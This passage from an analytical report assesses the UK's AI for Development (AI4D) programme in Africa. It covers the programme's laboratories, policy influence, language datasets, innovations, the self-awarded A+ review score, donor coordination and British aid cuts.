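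That review is the fullest public account of AI4D's results, and the department does not appear to have published a 2026 review. It covers 34 projects, 19 of them new and 15 begun under AI4D Africa. The £80 million collaboration as a whole seems to have no such report, so the results below are AI4D's unless otherwise stated.

### Laboratories

The promise of at least eight university laboratories is the one Britain has most clearly kept. The FCDO counted 12 in 11 countries, but IDRC alone pays for those in Mali and Burkina Faso, and those in Nigeria and Ethiopia did not yet exist. That leaves eight with British support: two in Senegal and one each in Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. The government's Digital Development Strategy of March 2024 set a 2030 deadline for this goal, as Vota points out, so Britain reached it about five years early. The eight include older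 laboratories, such as the one in Ghana.

The laboratories are still modest. AI4D supported 19 graduate and postgraduate students in its first year, nearly double its target but fewer than two per laboratory on average.

Much of the evidence comes from one university, Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. Its Responsible AI Lab produced three of the programme's six new datasets and accounted for all 513 recorded downloads. Seventeen researchers there are developing aids for disabled people, including an AI-enabled wheelchair. The French embassy has given the lab €1.03 million. Another team at the university, working through one of the health networks, trained a neural network on 25,344 recordings of mosquito wingbeats to tell species apart, with a success rate of 92 per cent. The FCDO gives no comparable detail for most of the other laboratories.

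In October 2025, the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* described a new AI safety hub in Cape Town as the twelfth laboratory, and IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* gives the same number. The FCDO had already counted 12 laboratories six months earlier, which would make the hub the thirteenth. Perhaps one of the two planned laboratories had still not opened, but neither funder explains the difference.

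### Regulatory frameworks

AI4D's grantees contributed to the national AI strategies of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, and to the African Union's continental strategy. They also helped governments in Senegal, Benin and Ghana put strategies and frameworks into practice. The FCDO counted 11 new policies or regulations that drew on the programme's evidence, matching its target.

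This falls well short of helping ten countries to create sound regulatory frameworks. A strategy sets out what a government intends to do, while a working framework needs rules that bind companies and public bodies, an authority with the staff and powers to enforce them, and somewhere for people to complain. A researcher who comments on a draft may also have little effect on the final text, and the government may then take years to legislate.

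The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, released the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI in July 2026, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The think tank's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* gives Africa an average score of 22 out of 100, the lowest of any region, against 35 worldwide. Researchers looked at 39 African countries and found 170 cases in which a framework covered one of the index's topics. Only 21 per cent of those were legally enforceable, which works out to about 36 cases, or fewer than one per country. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of the African indicators had no framework of any kind.

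Six African countries scored above the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. AI4D's grantees had worked on AI strategies in four of them, which is encouraging, but the programme had chosen countries whose governments were already interested in AI. Senegal, Uganda and South Africa had the same kind of help and scored below the average. The researchers also documented uses of AI that they class as an unacceptable risk in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, three of the six countries whose strategies the grantees helped to draft.

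The FCDO counts rising scores on the index as a sign of AI4D's success and expects to report a good result in its 2026/27 review. The review will probably feature Nigeria, which climbed from 80th to 38th place in two years. TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa’s highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* attributes the rise to the Nigerian government's own work, including data protection rules, a large training scheme and the AI strategy that AI4D's grantees contributed to.

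The two editions are also not strictly comparable. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) records that the think tank revised its measurement framework between them, so a country's score could change even if its policies did not. The FCDO and IDRC also fund the index through AI4D, and the think tank runs two other projects with their money. The index's findings on Africa hardly flatter its funders, so there is little reason to suspect bias, but AI4D is in effect paying for the index that the FCDO will use to assess it.

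### African languages

The promise to the speakers of 46 African languages had produced very little by April 2025. The £8 million hub that the FCDO was funding with the Gates Foundation was "only now close to being launched". Only one of the grantees' six datasets concerned language, and it contains recordings of people from different parts of Ghana reading the same three scripts aloud in English.

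Work has since begun. In January 2026 the Masakhane African Languages Hub invited African researchers, start-ups and community groups to propose datasets for 50 languages, with support from Google.org, the FCDO, IDRC and the Gates Foundation, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). A month later, at the AI summit in India, the UK government presented British support for the hub as a new initiative to make AI accessible in 40 languages, "benefitting up to 700 million people". The target was six languages fewer than in 2023 but covered the same number of people, and the government did not explain either figure.

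The hub's next round of grants attracted more than 800 applications from 64 countries. In August 2026 the hub chose 26 projects to create datasets, build models or deploy language tools, each eligible for up to $250,000, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). If every project received the maximum, the round would cost $6.5 million. The hub's partners in the round were the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org, so the FCDO can claim little of it for AI4D, though the round fits the wider collaboration's aims.

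Grants of this kind take time to turn into usable data, and longer to turn into products. By late 2026 AI4D had helped create an institution that could work on the language goal. It is unknown how many of the 700 million people had gained anything from it.

### Innovators

In 2023 the government promised to lower the barriers that African innovators face. The FCDO reported that a laboratory at the African Centre for Technology Studies in Kenya was mentoring 13 of them to refine and expand their products responsibly. It also reported that health projects that began under AI4D Africa reached 1,100 people in the year.

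AI4D could name only one innovation that had reached a large scale, and it had inherited that one too. The innovation is an AI system that Jacaranda Health uses in Kenya to sort messages from pregnant women and new mothers by urgency. AI4D was preparing a project to take the system to other countries and to study how it spread.

A year later, Britain's development minister made a much larger claim, crediting Jacaranda's chatbot with helping "millions of women in Kenya" to manage the risks of pregnancy safely (Chapman, 2026, *Baroness Chapman's speech on transforming scientific discovery at the Global Partnerships Conference*). Jacaranda may well have that many users, but it had built and expanded the service before British money reached AI4D, and the FCDO did not include those users in its own figure of 1,100.

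Results from newer projects are uneven. AI4D counted 57 innovations in health, many of them from programmes IDRC was already running in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East as well as Africa. It counted one in agriculture, one for gender and disability, and none in education or climate resilience. The FCDO admitted that finding the right approach and partners for education, climate and disability had taken longer than it expected.

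The programme has made some progress on two barriers, money and computing power. AI4D's innovators attracted £950,000 from other funders. If the FCDO included the French grant to the Ghanaian laboratory in that figure, worth roughly £870,000 at early 2025 exchange rates, the other projects raised only about £80,000. In February 2026, the UK government announced that it would help to build an AI4D Compute Hub at the University of Cape Town, but it did not say how much capacity the hub would have.

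The best example from the private sector, which is named in the goal, is in South Africa. Researchers there had installed 30 air quality sensors, costing about $100 each, and planned another 120. Evotel, an internet provider, agreed to let them use its network to install sensors across the country.

### Global influence

The FCDO recorded 67 occasions on which others sought out African institutions for their expertise, against a target of 20. Better evidence of demand for that expertise came in 2026, when the UN appointed the members of its first independent scientific panel on AI. Three of them came from AI4D's laboratories, according to AI4D. IDRC names two: Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda and Tegawendé Bissyandé of the CITADEL laboratory in Burkina Faso. IDRC alone funds CITADEL, so Britain can claim little credit for Bissyandé's appointment.

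African researchers on the panel will help decide which evidence governments see. But the 2023 goal was to make five countries influential, and members of an independent panel do not speak for their governments. Showing that AI4D had made a country influential would require an example of its government changing an international text or standard, and some sign that AI4D had helped. The African Union's strategy comes closest, because AI4D's grantees helped draft it and it gives African governments a shared negotiating position. The FCDO has not yet reported a negotiation in which the strategy made a difference.

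### The A+ score

The FCDO gave AI4D an A+ for its first year, meaning that it had moderately exceeded expectations. By then the department had paid out £6.46 million, about 12 per cent of its £53 million budget, and IDRC's money brought the year's spending to £7.5 million. (The UK government wrote in February 2026 that Britain "has contributed £58 million", but that is the total of its pledges.)

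The score is an average of results in five areas, weighted by importance. A sixth area, scaling, did not count in the first year.

| Area | Weight | Indicators with a target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' influence on policy | 23% | 6 of 6 | A++ |
| Research on AI governance and its effects | 23% | 1 of 3 | A+ |
| Datasets | 13% | 2 of 4 | A+ |
| Laboratories, networks and training | 23% | 3 of 3 | A+ |
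| Innovations | 18% | 1 of 5 | A+ |
| Scaling | 0% | 0 of 2 | None |

Ten of the 23 indicators had no target. The scores in two areas, which together make up 41 per cent of the total, each depended on a single number. Research received an A+ because grantees produced 19 working and conference papers instead of 10, although nobody had yet assessed the quality of the research. Innovation received an A+ based on the health projects alone.

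Some targets were also too low to mean much. For example, AI4D involved 66 policymakers in research against a target of 20, and the FCDO itself recommended more realistic targets for later years. Three other results matched their targets exactly. That can happen by chance, but outsiders could not check when the FCDO set the targets because it had not yet published the programme's results framework.

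The FCDO's programme lead and programme manager led the review of their own programme, and the head of their team's portfolio checked the review. IDRC had commissioned an outside evaluation from the consultancy Genesis Analytics, but that evaluation covered AI4D Africa.

The A+ is still reasonable, because a new programme has to sign contracts and find partners before it can change anything, and AI4D did so quickly. But the score covers only the activities and products that the FCDO calls outputs. The department set no targets for outcomes, such as better regulation or people helped, and used the first year's figures, including the 1,100 people reached, as a baseline for judging later years.

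### The funders after USAID's exit

The AI4D Funders Collaborative was supposed to keep donors from duplicating one another's work, and there are signs that it has. IDRC and the Gates Foundation planned the language hub together. The members have also compiled a database of early-stage projects funded by IDRC, the Gates Foundation, USAID and the German agency GIZ, so that any member can look for projects worth expanding.

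USAID had dropped out by the time of the FCDO's 2025 review, which mentions only the agency's "previous involvement". The Trump administration had begun to dismantle USAID that January. In February 2025 AI4D's website still thanked both Sida and USAID for additional funding, but the page now mentions only Sida. IDRC then turned to Canada's foreign ministry for money for computing, which USAID had been helping to fund. The hub in Cape Town may be the result, since Britain is building it with Canada, but it is unclear whether any American money remains in it.

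The FCDO has also stopped measuring how well the funders coordinate. It originally counted "convening funders around a common vision" among AI4D's outputs, but removed this during the first year. In the same review, it listed the Funders Collaborative among the programme's four main achievements and said it was becoming a recognised model. That may be true, but the department no longer has a target to test it against. Coordination matters because the FCDO sees a risk that donors will overwhelm the relatively few African institutions able to manage large grants. The University of Cape Town, for example, now has both the computing hub and the safety hub.

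### Additions since 2025

The university runs the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance. The hub's work covers the reliability of AI systems and their protection from attack, but it starts from harms that people in Africa already face. In one of its first projects, researchers are working with community organisations to classify and record the ways AI harms women and girls.

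The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, also announced in October 2025, may do more to show whether AI4D works. It has £2.75 million, including £1 million from the FCDO, for experiments that test which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), known for randomised trials of aid projects, will run it with the research organisation IDinsight. J-PAL (2025) describes the alliance as a key initiative of AI4D. Until then the programme had mostly counted tools and users. A trial could show whether a chatbot leads more teenagers to take an HIV test, which can't be learned from counting its users.

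In May 2026 the government announced AI for Development Science Breakthroughs, a programme that is separate from the £80 million collaboration and not specific to Africa. It is meant to test whether AI can speed up research on weather forecasting, crops and drugs. Chapman called it a "modest investment", and FCDO's *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs* describes three to five projects with small grants.

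### Cuts to British aid

These additions came while Britain was cutting the rest of its aid. The FCDO's budget for aid programmes is due to fall from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28, according to Bond, a network of British aid organisations (Bond, 2025). Bond's *FCDO annual report* (2026) describes cuts of up to 90 per cent for some African countries. In July 2026 the government named humanitarian aid, health, and climate and nature as its spending priorities. Vota noted that digital development was not among them.

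No published document shows a cut to AI4D. But to spend AI4D's full budget by March 2029, the FCDO would have to spend an average of about £11.6 million a year after the first year, nearly twice the first year's spending, while its total aid budget shrinks. Health projects such as Jacaranda's fit the new priorities well enough, but laboratories and language datasets will be harder to defend.

AI4D's grantees could also lose money even if the programme keeps its budget. The deepest cuts fall on the FCDO's country and regional programmes, which some grantees also depend on. For example, the head of the Responsible AI Lab in Ghana receives separate funding from the FCDO's office there for the lab's policy work.
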